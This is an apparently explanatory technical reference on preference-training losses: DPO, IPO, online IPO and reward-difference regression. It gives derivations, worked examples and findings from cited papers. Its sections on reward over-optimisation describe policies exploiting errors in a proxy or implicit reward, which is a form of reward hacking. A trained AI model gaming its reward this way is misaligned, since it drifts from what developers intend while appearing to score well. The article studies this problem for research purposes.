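# Regression losses for preference training: DPO, IPO, and fixed or dynamic margin targets

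## What are preference losses for, and what is reward over-optimisation?

Preference losses train a language model on comparisons. An annotator, either a person or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The loss uses thousands of these judgments to adjust how probable the model makes each response. Comparisons are useful because people often find it easier to judge two answers than to write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, spread quickly. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta's Llama 3 and the open model OLMo among the larger projects that had adopted it.

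A developer first trains a model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good answers, and finally trains it on comparisons between answers, which is called preference training. This last stage usually starts with two copies of the fine-tuned model. Training updates one copy, the policy π, and leaves the other, the reference policy π_ref, unchanged so that the developer can measure how far the policy has moved from it. The notation π(y|x) means the probability that the policy produces the whole response y given the prompt x.

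### From comparisons to a reward

Each item in the dataset holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. To learn from such items, one needs an assumption about where the verdicts come from, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that the probability of an annotator preferring y1 to y2 depends only on the gap between the two scores:

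p(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The annotator picks y1 50% of the time when the reward gap is 0, about 73% of the time when it is 1, and about 95% of the time when it is 3. No finite gap gives 100%, which later causes a problem for DPO. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

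A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train the network to make the observed verdicts as likely as possible. For a pair in which y1 is the preferred response, the loss is −log σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)). The training data are finite and noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with each other only 60 to 75% of the time.

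### The best policy for a given reward

Given a reward, the obvious thing to do is to train the policy to earn as much of it as possible. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older recipe, does this with a restraint attached. It maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The KL divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over those same responses. It equals zero when the two policies match, and it grows as the policy comes to favour responses that the reference would rarely give. The constant β sets the price of moving away. There is a reason to charge one: the reward model learned from responses of a certain kind, and its scores deserve less trust on responses of another kind. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty also keeps the policy's answers varied.

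This objective has an exact solution, and the whole family of losses in this reference rests on it. Fix a prompt x. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the policy's average of

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β.

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

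where Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r/β = log[π_r/π_ref] + log Z(x). Put that into the quantity to be minimised, and π_ref drops out, leaving log[π(y|x)/π_r(y|x)] − log Z(x). Its average over the policy's responses is KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π at all, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π equals π_r. So π_r is the optimal policy.

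A smaller β lets the same difference in reward change the policy more. Suppose two responses differ in reward by 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by e, about 2.7. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e^10, about 22,000. Both values of β are within the range that Rafailov and colleagues tried.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible text. RLHF avoids computing it by using reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes many small updates to the policy. This works, but it takes a lot of compute and can be unstable.

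### The implicit reward and the DPO loss

DPO takes the other way out. Turn the solution around, so that the reward stands alone on the left:

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Every policy is therefore optimal for some reward, which can be computed from the policy's probabilities. The term β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the policy's implicit reward. It omits β log Z(x), which is constant for each prompt and cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Rafailov and colleagues proved that if the reference gives every response nonzero probability, each set of rewards that differ only by a constant per prompt contains exactly one reward of this form, so the change of variables loses no generality.

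Now compare two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels in the subtraction:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = βh, with h = log[π_r(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)] − log[π_r(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x)].

The quantity h is the log-ratio margin. For a policy still in training, we compute it with π in place of π_r. It measures how much training has changed the probability of y1 relative to y2. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so h = 0. If training then doubles the probability of y1 and halves that of y2, h = log 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, this implies a reward gap of 0.139 and a 53.5% chance that an annotator prefers y1.

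One step remains. Put βh into the loss for fitting a reward model, in the place where the reward gap stood, and the DPO loss for a pair with y1 preferred is

−log σ(βh).

Training minimises the average loss over the dataset. The loss uses only the probabilities that two models give to two known texts, so it needs no separate reward model, no sampling during training and no Z(x). Each pair's gradient is weighted by β · σ(−βh), so a pair that the implicit reward ranks wrongly gets more weight than one it ranks correctly. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

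The margin h is relative, so it can grow even as both responses become less likely. If training halves the probability of the preferred response and cuts that of the rejected one to an eighth of its original value, h is again log 4, as in the example above. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case. A model of 1 billion parameters was trained on pairs of routes through a graph, where only the preferred route was a Hamiltonian cycle (one that visits every vertex once and returns to its start). Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, but the model generated no correct routes when asked to produce them.

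### When the proxy and the truth part ways

The discussion so far treats the reward as given. In practice, the developer cares about a true reward that nobody can write down, and has only a proxy reward estimated from data. Reward over-optimisation occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward, or moves the policy further from the reference, while the true reward falls. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

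Measuring over-optimisation with human judgements is expensive because the true reward must be evaluated repeatedly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. On these labels they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies, mostly of 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies alone. Because scoring a response with the gold model costs almost nothing, they could track both the gold and proxy rewards throughout optimisation.

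*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* optimised against the proxy reward with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL distance of best-of-n from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are fitted constants. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The paper chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats of KL (the unit for natural logarithms), before testing it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, so the later data tested a prediction rather than just a fit.

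Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses leaving the range on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may reward length itself, even long past the point where it helps. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not isolate the cause experimentally. In the simplest case, noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, then half of each apparent gain is noise, but the other half is real, so the true reward keeps rising.

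A larger β may not prevent over-optimisation either. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty changed how far the policy moved from its starting point but not its gold reward at a given distance, so it worked much like early stopping. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Coste and colleagues repeated the design with open models, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some runs, a quarter of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. With those noisy labels and a single proxy reward model, a strong enough penalty eliminated over-optimisation but significantly reduced performance.

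These experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used small models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) applied the design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They studied how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of preference data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 2.3 nats. The law fitted their measurements with an R² between 97% and 99%. However, they optimised by best-of-n and by tilting the policy towards high proxy scores, not with a preference loss.

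True reward does not always rise and then fall as a policy is optimised against a proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple counterexample, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy ranks all responses correctly, so choosing by it does no systematic harm. Harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation pushes the policy towards.

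### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO trains no separate reward model, so it is less obvious what proxy could be over-optimised. The original DPO paper reports a slight drop in performance late in one training run and raises over-optimisation as a possible cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) concedes that the idea is not well defined for such methods, but identifies the implicit reward as the proxy. DPO fits this reward to the same kind of data, with the same loss, as an ordinary reward model. In RLHF, an error in the reward model does its damage when a second stage of training exploits it, whereas in DPO the fitted reward already determines the policy, so an error about an unfamiliar response is also a wrong probability for that response. More optimisation then means more training steps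 or a smaller β, and the KL distance still measures how far the policy has moved. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality first rises and then falls with that distance, both for DPO and for its rival IPO (Identity Preference Optimization). A recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also uses the term "over-optimisation" in this wider sense.

There is also direct evidence that the implicit reward is an imperfect proxy, and often a worse one than a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. The implicit rewards depended more on the exact words of a response. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, the implicit rewards ranked them less accurately than the separate models did. On new subject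 matter (mathematics and code), the implicit rewards were as accurate or more accurate, so the weakness is specific to wording.

The choice of loss determines how training changes βh on each pair, and therefore the implicit reward and the policy. DPO's logistic loss always pushes βh higher. IPO sets the same fixed target for every pair, and a third approach, which Fisch and colleagues studied, sets each pair's target to the gap that a separate reward model assigns.

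## Why does DPO let the margin grow without limit, and how does IPO stop it?

No finite margin minimizes the DPO loss on a pair with one label. If the label favours y1, the slope of the loss with respect to h is −β · σ(−βh), which is negative at every finite h, so a larger margin always gives a slightly lower loss. The loss is about 0.007 at βh = 5 and about 0.00005 at βh = 10, and it approaches zero as h goes to infinity.

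Things change when several annotators judge the same pair and disagree. Let p be the share of labels that favour y1. The average loss is then

−p · log σ(βh) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βh),

and its slope is β · (σ(βh) − p). Labels for y1 push the margin up and labels for y2 push it down. The two balance where σ(βh) = p, which means

βh = log[p/(1 − p)].

This is DPO's minimiser for one pair if training can set the pair's margin freely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the same result in terms of odds. They show that perfect training multiplies the reference policy's odds of y1 over y2 by [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β). With p = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the factor is 4^10, or about a million. With β = 1, it is 4. So as long as the annotators disagree, β controls how far training moves the policy from the reference.

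But when a pair has only one label, and it favors y1, p = 1. The log-odds are then infinite and remain infinite when divided by β, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β. Having only one label per pair is normal in practice. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that the vast majority of preference datasets either use one rater per pair or publish only the aggregate verdict.

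Even when a pair has a few labels, they often all agree by chance. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a pair where the true probability of preferring y1 is 0.8. Three independent labels on such a pair all agree 52% of the time, and five all agree 33% of the time. A single label has a 20% chance of favouring the worse response, in which case the loss drives the margin to infinity in the wrong direction.

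β still affects how fast the margin grows. If gradient descent acted directly on h, βh would grow roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so any real training run ends with a finite margin. But the learning rate and the length of the run help determine that margin, which is not what a developer who sets β intends. Fisch and colleagues also conclude that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot make training converge to a different one.

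Ordinary RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so in theory it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is milder in RLHF because the reward model underfits. The optimal reward gap for a pair with one label is infinite, but a regularised reward model learns only a finite gap, so the second stage of training uses moderate rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

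### Where the probability goes

An infinite margin forces the rejected response's probability to zero, but it does not determine which responses receive the freed probability. Fisch and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for every response. In this case, every global minimiser of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every pair, whatever the value of β (Proposition 1). A policy is such a minimiser, in the limit, if it gives zero probability to every rejected response and any probability above zero to every preferred one (Corollary 1).

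"Any probability above zero" is a very weak requirement. Suppose the reference policy gives 25% each to four responses, of which one is preferred, one is rejected and two are not in the dataset. The DPO loss is zero for a policy that puts all its probability on the preferred response, but it is also zero for a policy that puts 0.01% on the preferred response and 99.99% on the two unseen ones.

Fisch and colleagues argue that a model with billions of parameters and at most a few annotations per pair is closer than it seems to having a separate parameter for every response. Real networks share parameters between responses, which constrains them, but this does not necessarily help. Their second example is a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently and ignores word order, so all responses depend on the same small set of word scores.

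For example, say a model's vocabulary is five equally likely words (the, cat, dog, sat, down), and an annotator prefers "the cat sat down" to "the dog sat down". The DPO gradient raises the score of "cat", lowers the score of "dog" by the same amount and leaves the other three scores unchanged. At the start, every four-word string has a probability of 0.16%. Once both scores have moved by 3, the margin h is 6, which looks like successful training. But the probability of the preferred sentence has fallen to 0.007%, and that of "cat cat cat cat" has risen to 57%.

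Fisch and colleagues prove a general version for two responses of equal length. DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability and shifts probability towards a string that repeats the word with the largest surplus in the preferred response. Only the bound has to fall steadily, so the probability itself can rise at first, as in the example above, where it peaks at about 0.22%. The decline is fastest when the two responses are nearly identical, so stopping early enough to protect near-duplicates leaves clearly different pairs undertrained.

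Language models are not bag-of-words models, and these propositions do not predict how much probability a particular model will lose, but they do show that nothing in the loss prevents the decline. Fisch and colleagues also cite several studies from 2024 that observed or analysed falling probabilities for preferred responses under DPO.

### Replacing log-odds with a win rate

IPO comes from Azar and colleagues, whose preprint dates from October 2023. They began with a more general objective, which they called ΨPO. For a fixed prompt, it maximises

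average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here y is a response from the policy, y′ is a response from a fixed distribution μ, and p(y ≻ y′) is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′. In practice, μ is whatever produced the responses in the dataset. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty.

RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ to the log-odds function, Ψ(q) = log[q/(1 − q)]. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of p(y ≻ y′) are r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus a constant, which gives the RLHF objective.

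In this view, DPO's problem comes from the shape of the log-odds function. Raising the probability of winning a comparison from 50% to 60% increases the log-odds by 0.41. Raising it from 99% to 99.33% increases them by the same amount, although hardly any annotator would notice the difference. Raising it to 100% makes them infinite, and no KL penalty with a finite coefficient can outweigh that.

IPO uses the identity function instead, Ψ(q) = q. The quantity to maximise becomes

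average of p(y ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where p(y ≻ μ) is the win rate of y, meaning its average probability of beating a response drawn from μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accordingly describes IPO as the RLHF objective with a different reward. The solution from the previous section therefore applies, with the win rate as r and τ as β, and the optimal policy has the margin

h(y, y′) = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ.

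*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives IPO from this same relation. Two win rates can differ by at most 1, so the optimal margin cannot exceed 1/τ. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as the intuitive reason IPO resists over-optimisation, because DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term, while a bounded preference probability cannot. The derivation also does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so it still works when annotators' preferences are cyclic.

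Azar and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses, a uniform reference policy and annotators who always prefer the first response. The average win rates against a response drawn from a uniform μ are 3/4 for the first and 1/4 for the second, counting comparisons of a response with itself as 50%. IPO's optimal policy therefore picks the first response with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 99.3% for τ = 0.1, 62% for τ = 1 and 51% for τ = 10. DPO's optimal policy picks it 100% of the time in all three cases.

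### From win rates to labels

The formula for the optimal margin suggests a regression. Draw pairs y and y′ from μ, and minimise the average of

(h(y, y′) − [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)]/τ)².

The optimal policy brings this to zero, and it is the only minimiser if μ and π_ref can produce exactly the same responses. But the win rates are unknown. A dataset records only which response the annotator preferred in each pair, which we can write as a label I that equals 1 for y and 0 for y′.

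Azar and colleagues proved that the label I can replace the difference in win rates, but only on average over all pairs. On any given pair the two are different quantities, because I averages to p(y ≻ y′), the probability that y beats y′.

Expand both squares. The h² terms are identical, and the squared targets do not depend on the policy, so only the averages of h times the target need to match. Write a(y) for log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], so that h = a(y) − a(y′). Multiply h by the difference in win rates and average over pairs. Since responses from μ beat other responses from μ half the time on average, the result is

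2 · average of a(y) · p(y ≻ μ) − average of a(y).

We now multiply h by the label instead. For a fixed y, the label averages to p(y ≻ μ). For a fixed y′, it averages to 1 − p(y′ ≻ μ), because the label is 1 when y′ loses. Subtracting the second part from the first gives the same expression as before. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant and have the same minimiser.

The proof assumes that y and y′ are independent draws from the same distribution. A dataset that pairs a strong model's answers with a weak model's answers violates this assumption, so the exact link between the loss and the IPO objective no longer holds.

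One more step produces the familiar form of the loss. Each labelled pair can enter the regression in two orders. With the preferred response first, the label is 1 and the squared error is (h − 1/τ)². With the rejected response first, the label is 0, the margin changes sign, and the squared error is (−h)², or h². Their average is

½ · [(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant, so it doesn't affect training. Dropping it leaves the IPO loss, (h − 1/(2τ))². The two orders of the pair have targets of 1/τ and 0, and IPO's fixed target is their midpoint. The slope of the loss is 2(h − 1/(2τ)), which is negative below the target and positive above it. Gradient descent therefore lowers a margin that overshoots the target, which DPO never does on a pair with one label.

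To test this, Azar and colleagues trained tiny policies over three responses a, b and c, with one label for each pair: a over b, b over c and a over c. After 18,000 steps, DPO had put all the probability on a for every value of τ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as τ increased. They also report that DPO pushes a response's probability to zero if the response never wins a comparison, regardless of τ. This matters because many responses in a small dataset appear only once.

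These experiments did not use a language model, and the paper leaves that test to future work. Later evidence is less favourable, since IPO also over-optimises, as the previous section reported. A finite target limits how far apart training pushes two responses, but it does not guarantee that pushing them apart improves the policy.

Part of the explanation may be that the IPO loss, like the DPO loss, depends only on a ratio. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO keeps the odds between the two responses near those of the reference, but not the probability of each response. If τ = 0.5, the target is h = 1, which a policy can reach by making the preferred response a thousand times less likely than under the reference and the rejected one about 2,700 times less likely. IPO removes the infinite margins of Proposition 1, but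 on a dataset of separate pairs it still allows probability to shift to unseen responses.

### Is the fixed margin one or one half?

The constant in the IPO loss differs between papers because of notation, which can mislead anyone who copies a setting from one paper into another. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, puts the regularisation constant inside the square, with a target of one half. Fisch and colleagues treat IPO as a special case of reward regression in which the preferred response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, so their target is one. Later they write the target for h as 1/τ, where Azar and colleagues have 1/(2τ).

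| Where | Loss on one pair | Target for h | Target if the constant is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | (h − 1/(2τ))² | 1/(2τ) | 5 |
| *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* | (h − 1/(2β))² | 1/(2β) | 5 |
| *Explicit Preference Optimization* | (h − 1/(2λ))² | 1/(2λ) | 5 |
| *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* | (βh − 1/2)² | 1/(2β) | 5 |
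| Fisch and colleagues, as reward regression | (βh − 1)² | 1/β | 10 |
| Fisch and colleagues, in their analysis of optima | (h − 1/τ)² | 1/τ | 10 |

In Azar's notation, the target is τh = 1/2. Setting β = 2τ turns this into βh = 1, which describes the same policy. The factor of two arises because some of each response's comparisons are against itself, so with two responses and a unanimous preference, the win rates differ by only one half. Doubling both the win-rate reward and the KL coefficient makes the reward gap equal to one and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. From here on, the fixed target is βh = 1 with β = 2τ.

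The last column of the table shows the effect of the convention. With a constant of 0.1, the first four versions multiply the odds of the preferred response by e^5, or about 150, and the last two multiply them by e^10, or about 22,000. Moving the constant inside the square also rescales the gradient. The loss (τh − 1/2)² equals τ² · (h − 1/(2τ))², so it has the same minimiser as (h − 1/(2τ))², but its gradient is 100 times smaller at τ = 0.1. Algorithm 1 in Azar's paper multiplies the squared error by τ, which gives another scale. A learning rate that suits one version may therefore not suit another.

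DPO would also stop increasing the margin at βh = 1 if 73% of the labels favoured the first response, since log(0.73/0.27) is about 1. So on a pair with a single label, IPO reaches the margin that DPO would reach if roughly one annotator in four had disagreed.

### What happens with repeated labels

A "fixed target" describes the IPO loss on one label, and its minimiser is fixed only if every pair has one label or a unanimous set. Suppose again that a share p of the labels favours y1. The average loss on the pair is

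p · (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p) · (h + 1/(2τ))²,

because a label for y2 reverses the sign of the target. The minimum of a sum of squared errors lies at the weighted average of the targets, so

h = (2p − 1)/(2τ), or βh = 2p − 1.

When annotators split evenly on a pair, the best margin is zero. It increases linearly with the share of votes for the preferred response, reaching 1 when all annotators agree.

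| Share of labels for y1 | DPO: βh = log[p/(1 − p)] | IPO: βh = 2p − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

When each pair is labeled several times, DPO and IPO both have targets that depend on the pair, and their margins are finite as long as at least one labeler disagrees. When the labels are almost evenly split, the methods differ mainly in scale, with DPO's margin about twice as large at the same β. The difference becomes serious when the labels are nearly or completely unanimous, as they always are in a dataset with one label per pair.

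A network also averages over pairs that it cannot distinguish. If a hundred similar pairs have one label each and 80 of the labels agree, a model that treats the pairs alike will settle near the margin for p = 0.8 under either loss. The amount of averaging depends on how much the model generalises rather than memorises individual pairs. The calculation also assumes that each margin can change independently. When the same response appears in several pairs, the constant targets can contradict one another, as a later section explains.

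### The choice of opponent, and online IPO

The IPO objective scores each response by its win rate against responses sampled from a distribution μ, so the optimal policy depends on μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes this policy as an explicit function of the annotators' preferences, μ and the reference policy. Two developers whose annotators have the same preferences can therefore end up with different policies if they sample different responses for the annotators to judge.

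Circular preferences show the effect most clearly. Suppose three responses behave like rock, paper and scissors, the reference policy is uniform, and 80% of the responses from μ are rock, with 10% each for the other two. The win rate is then 85% for paper and 15% for scissors. With τ = 0.1, the optimal policy makes paper about 1,100 times as likely as scissors, although scissors always beats paper in a direct comparison. This result is correct, because paper is the best reply to an opponent who mostly plays rock.

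Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, removed the dependence on a fixed opponent. In their online IPO, the current policy generates both responses in each pair, a trained preference model labels them, and the policy trains on the same squared loss as before. The opponent therefore changes as the policy changes. The gradient does not pass through the sampling step, so each update treats the new pairs as fixed data.

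Training can come to rest only where the average gradient is zero. Replacing μ with π in the IPO solution gives the condition

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ).

The policy π now appears on both sides, so the equation is a condition that π must satisfy, namely that it is the best reply to itself. Calandriello and colleagues recognised this as the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where neither can do better by changing alone. Each policy's payoff is the probability that its response beats the other's, minus τ times its own KL distance from the reference, plus τ times its opponent's. In the rock–paper–scissors case with a uniform reference, the equilibrium is the uniform policy, which no longer favours paper.

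They also proved that the average online IPO update is identical to the update from self-play, in which a policy improves its payoff against a frozen copy of itself. These two results identify where training can stop, but they don't guarantee that it will get there, since self-play in games can circle an equilibrium without converging to it. The preference model that labels the pairs also defines the equilibrium, so an error in that model changes the equilibrium.

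Online DPO generally leads to a different resting point than online IPO. Calandriello and colleagues showed that when there are only two possible responses, the two methods share a resting point only if annotators are exactly indifferent between the responses. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the ordinary RLHF solution is a resting point of online DPO.

### What a constant target costs

With one label per pair, IPO sets the same target margin for a pair with one dangerous answer and one sound answer as for a pair whose answers differ only by a comma. Critics can object that the first pair deserves a larger margin. Defenders of IPO can answer that a single label doesn't show how much the answers differ, so any loss that uses only that label has to treat the two pairs alike. DPO does too, with a target of infinity for both. If more labels were collected, annotators would agree about the first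 pair and split on the second, and IPO would then shrink the second margin without any change to the loss.

That answer is correct, but repeated labels are expensive, and a pair that everyone judges the same way has βh = 1 whether the gap in quality is clear or enormous. Setting larger or smaller targets for individual pairs therefore requires another source of information, such as the scores of a reward model.

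A second drawback is that IPO can leave a pair wrongly ranked when the reference policy strongly favours the worse response. Chen and colleagues examined whether trained policies rank pairs correctly, meaning that they give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The margin h cannot show this on its own, because it measures only the change from the reference. When the IPO loss is zero, the policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one equal the reference's log-odds plus 1/(2τ). If the reference's log-odds are below −1/(2τ), the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

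Suppose τ = 0.1, so that the target is h = 5, and the reference policy makes the rejected response e^8 (about 3,000) times as likely as the preferred one. Perfect IPO training reduces this factor to e^3 and then stops, leaving the rejected response about 20 times as likely. Gaps of this size arise easily with long responses, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A difference of 0.1 per token adds up to 10 over 100 tokens.

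Chen and colleagues mention two remedies. One is to make 1/(2τ) large enough for the worst pair in the dataset, which weakens the regularisation on all the others. The other is to give each pair its own margin, based on how strongly the reference model favours the wrong response.

DPO avoids this limit in theory, since an unlimited margin eventually overturns any ranking, but in practice the margin rarely grows that far. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly when the validation loss reached its minimum. The experiments covered only one dataset and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They did not include training with IPO, so the IPO result is a theorem about zero loss, not a measurement.

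How much a wrong ranking matters is also debatable. The KL penalty is meant to preserve some of the reference model's preferences, so even an exact solution of the RLHF objective can leave some pairs in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfectly optimised policy would rank between 67% and 100% of pairs correctly, across four open models and values of β from 0.01 to 10. They explicitly do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. In their DPO run with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept improving. A margin target large enough to correct every ranking could therefore make the responses the policy generates worse.

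## How does a loss that regresses on reward differences work?

Reward-difference regression sets each pair's target margin to the gap between the scores that a reward model gives the two responses. It starts from the same equation as DPO. If π_r is the optimal policy for a reward r, then

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = βh.

DPO uses this equation to substitute βh for the reward gap. Regression keeps both sides and penalises the squared difference between them:

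(βh − [r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)])².

The loss on a pair is zero when the policy has the same margin as the optimal policy for r. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of both terms and leaves the square unchanged, so nobody has to label one response as the winner. The equation holds for any finite reward, whether or not annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, so r can come from a neural network, a formula or a program that checks answers.

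### One training step

Each training example is a prompt with two responses, which can come from an existing preference dataset or from a language model that answers the prompt twice. The reward model then scores both responses. If the set of pairs is fixed, a developer can score them all once, before training starts. Fisch and colleagues point out that scoring is easy to split across machines and takes much less time than generating text, and that the reward model can be larger than the policy.

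The next step is to compute four log-probabilities, one from the policy and one from the reference policy for each response. The texts are already known, so each of these takes a single pass through a network. Suppose β = 0.1 and the numbers are as follows:

| | Policy | Reference | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log-probability of y1 | −42 | −43 | 1 | 2.3 |
| log-probability of y2 | −55 | −51 | −4 | 1.1 |

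The margin h is 1 − (−4) = 5, so βh = 0.5. The target is the reward gap, 1.2. βh is 0.7 below the target, so the loss is 0.7² = 0.49.

The last step is to update the policy using the gradient of the loss, which is

2β · (βh − [r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)]) · (∇log π(y1|x) − ∇log π(y2|x)).

In the example, the number in front of the last bracket is 2 · 0.1 · (−0.7) = −0.14, so gradient descent makes y1 more likely relative to y2. If the reward gap had been 0.2, the number would have been +0.06, and gradient descent would have reduced the margin. DPO's gradient has the same last bracket, but with y1 preferred, its number would be −0.038 for either reward gap. Like DPO and IPO, the loss controls only a ratio, so both responses can become less likely.

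This step doesn't use the annotator's label, which matters only if the developer used it earlier to train the reward model. When the annotator preferred y1 but the reward model scores y2 higher, the target is negative and training favours y2. This corrects a mislabelled pair if the reward model is right, but overrides a correct label if the reward model is wrong.

### Four versions between February and June 2024

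Several groups arrived at this loss at almost the same time. Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) published it in February as value-based calibration, in *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*. Developers at the time often used a reward model to rank sampled responses, then discarded the scores and trained on the ranking. If one response scores far above two others that are nearly tied, a ranking loss can leave the middle response closer in probability to the best one than to the lowest. Mao and colleagues traced the problem to DPO's substitution step, which removes the reward along with Z(x). Value-based calibration instead subtracts one response's equation from the other's, which removes only Z(x).

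Their target is the reward gap divided by the standard deviation of the rewards on that prompt. They estimated the standard deviation from 8 responses per dialogue prompt and 16 per Reddit post, all sampled from the fine-tuned model before training. Dividing by it amounts to setting a separate KL penalty for each prompt, proportional to the spread of its rewards. The drawback is that when all responses to a prompt score almost the same, the spread may be mostly noise in the reward model, yet a gap of one standard deviation still produces a target of 1, as it would if the responses differed widely.

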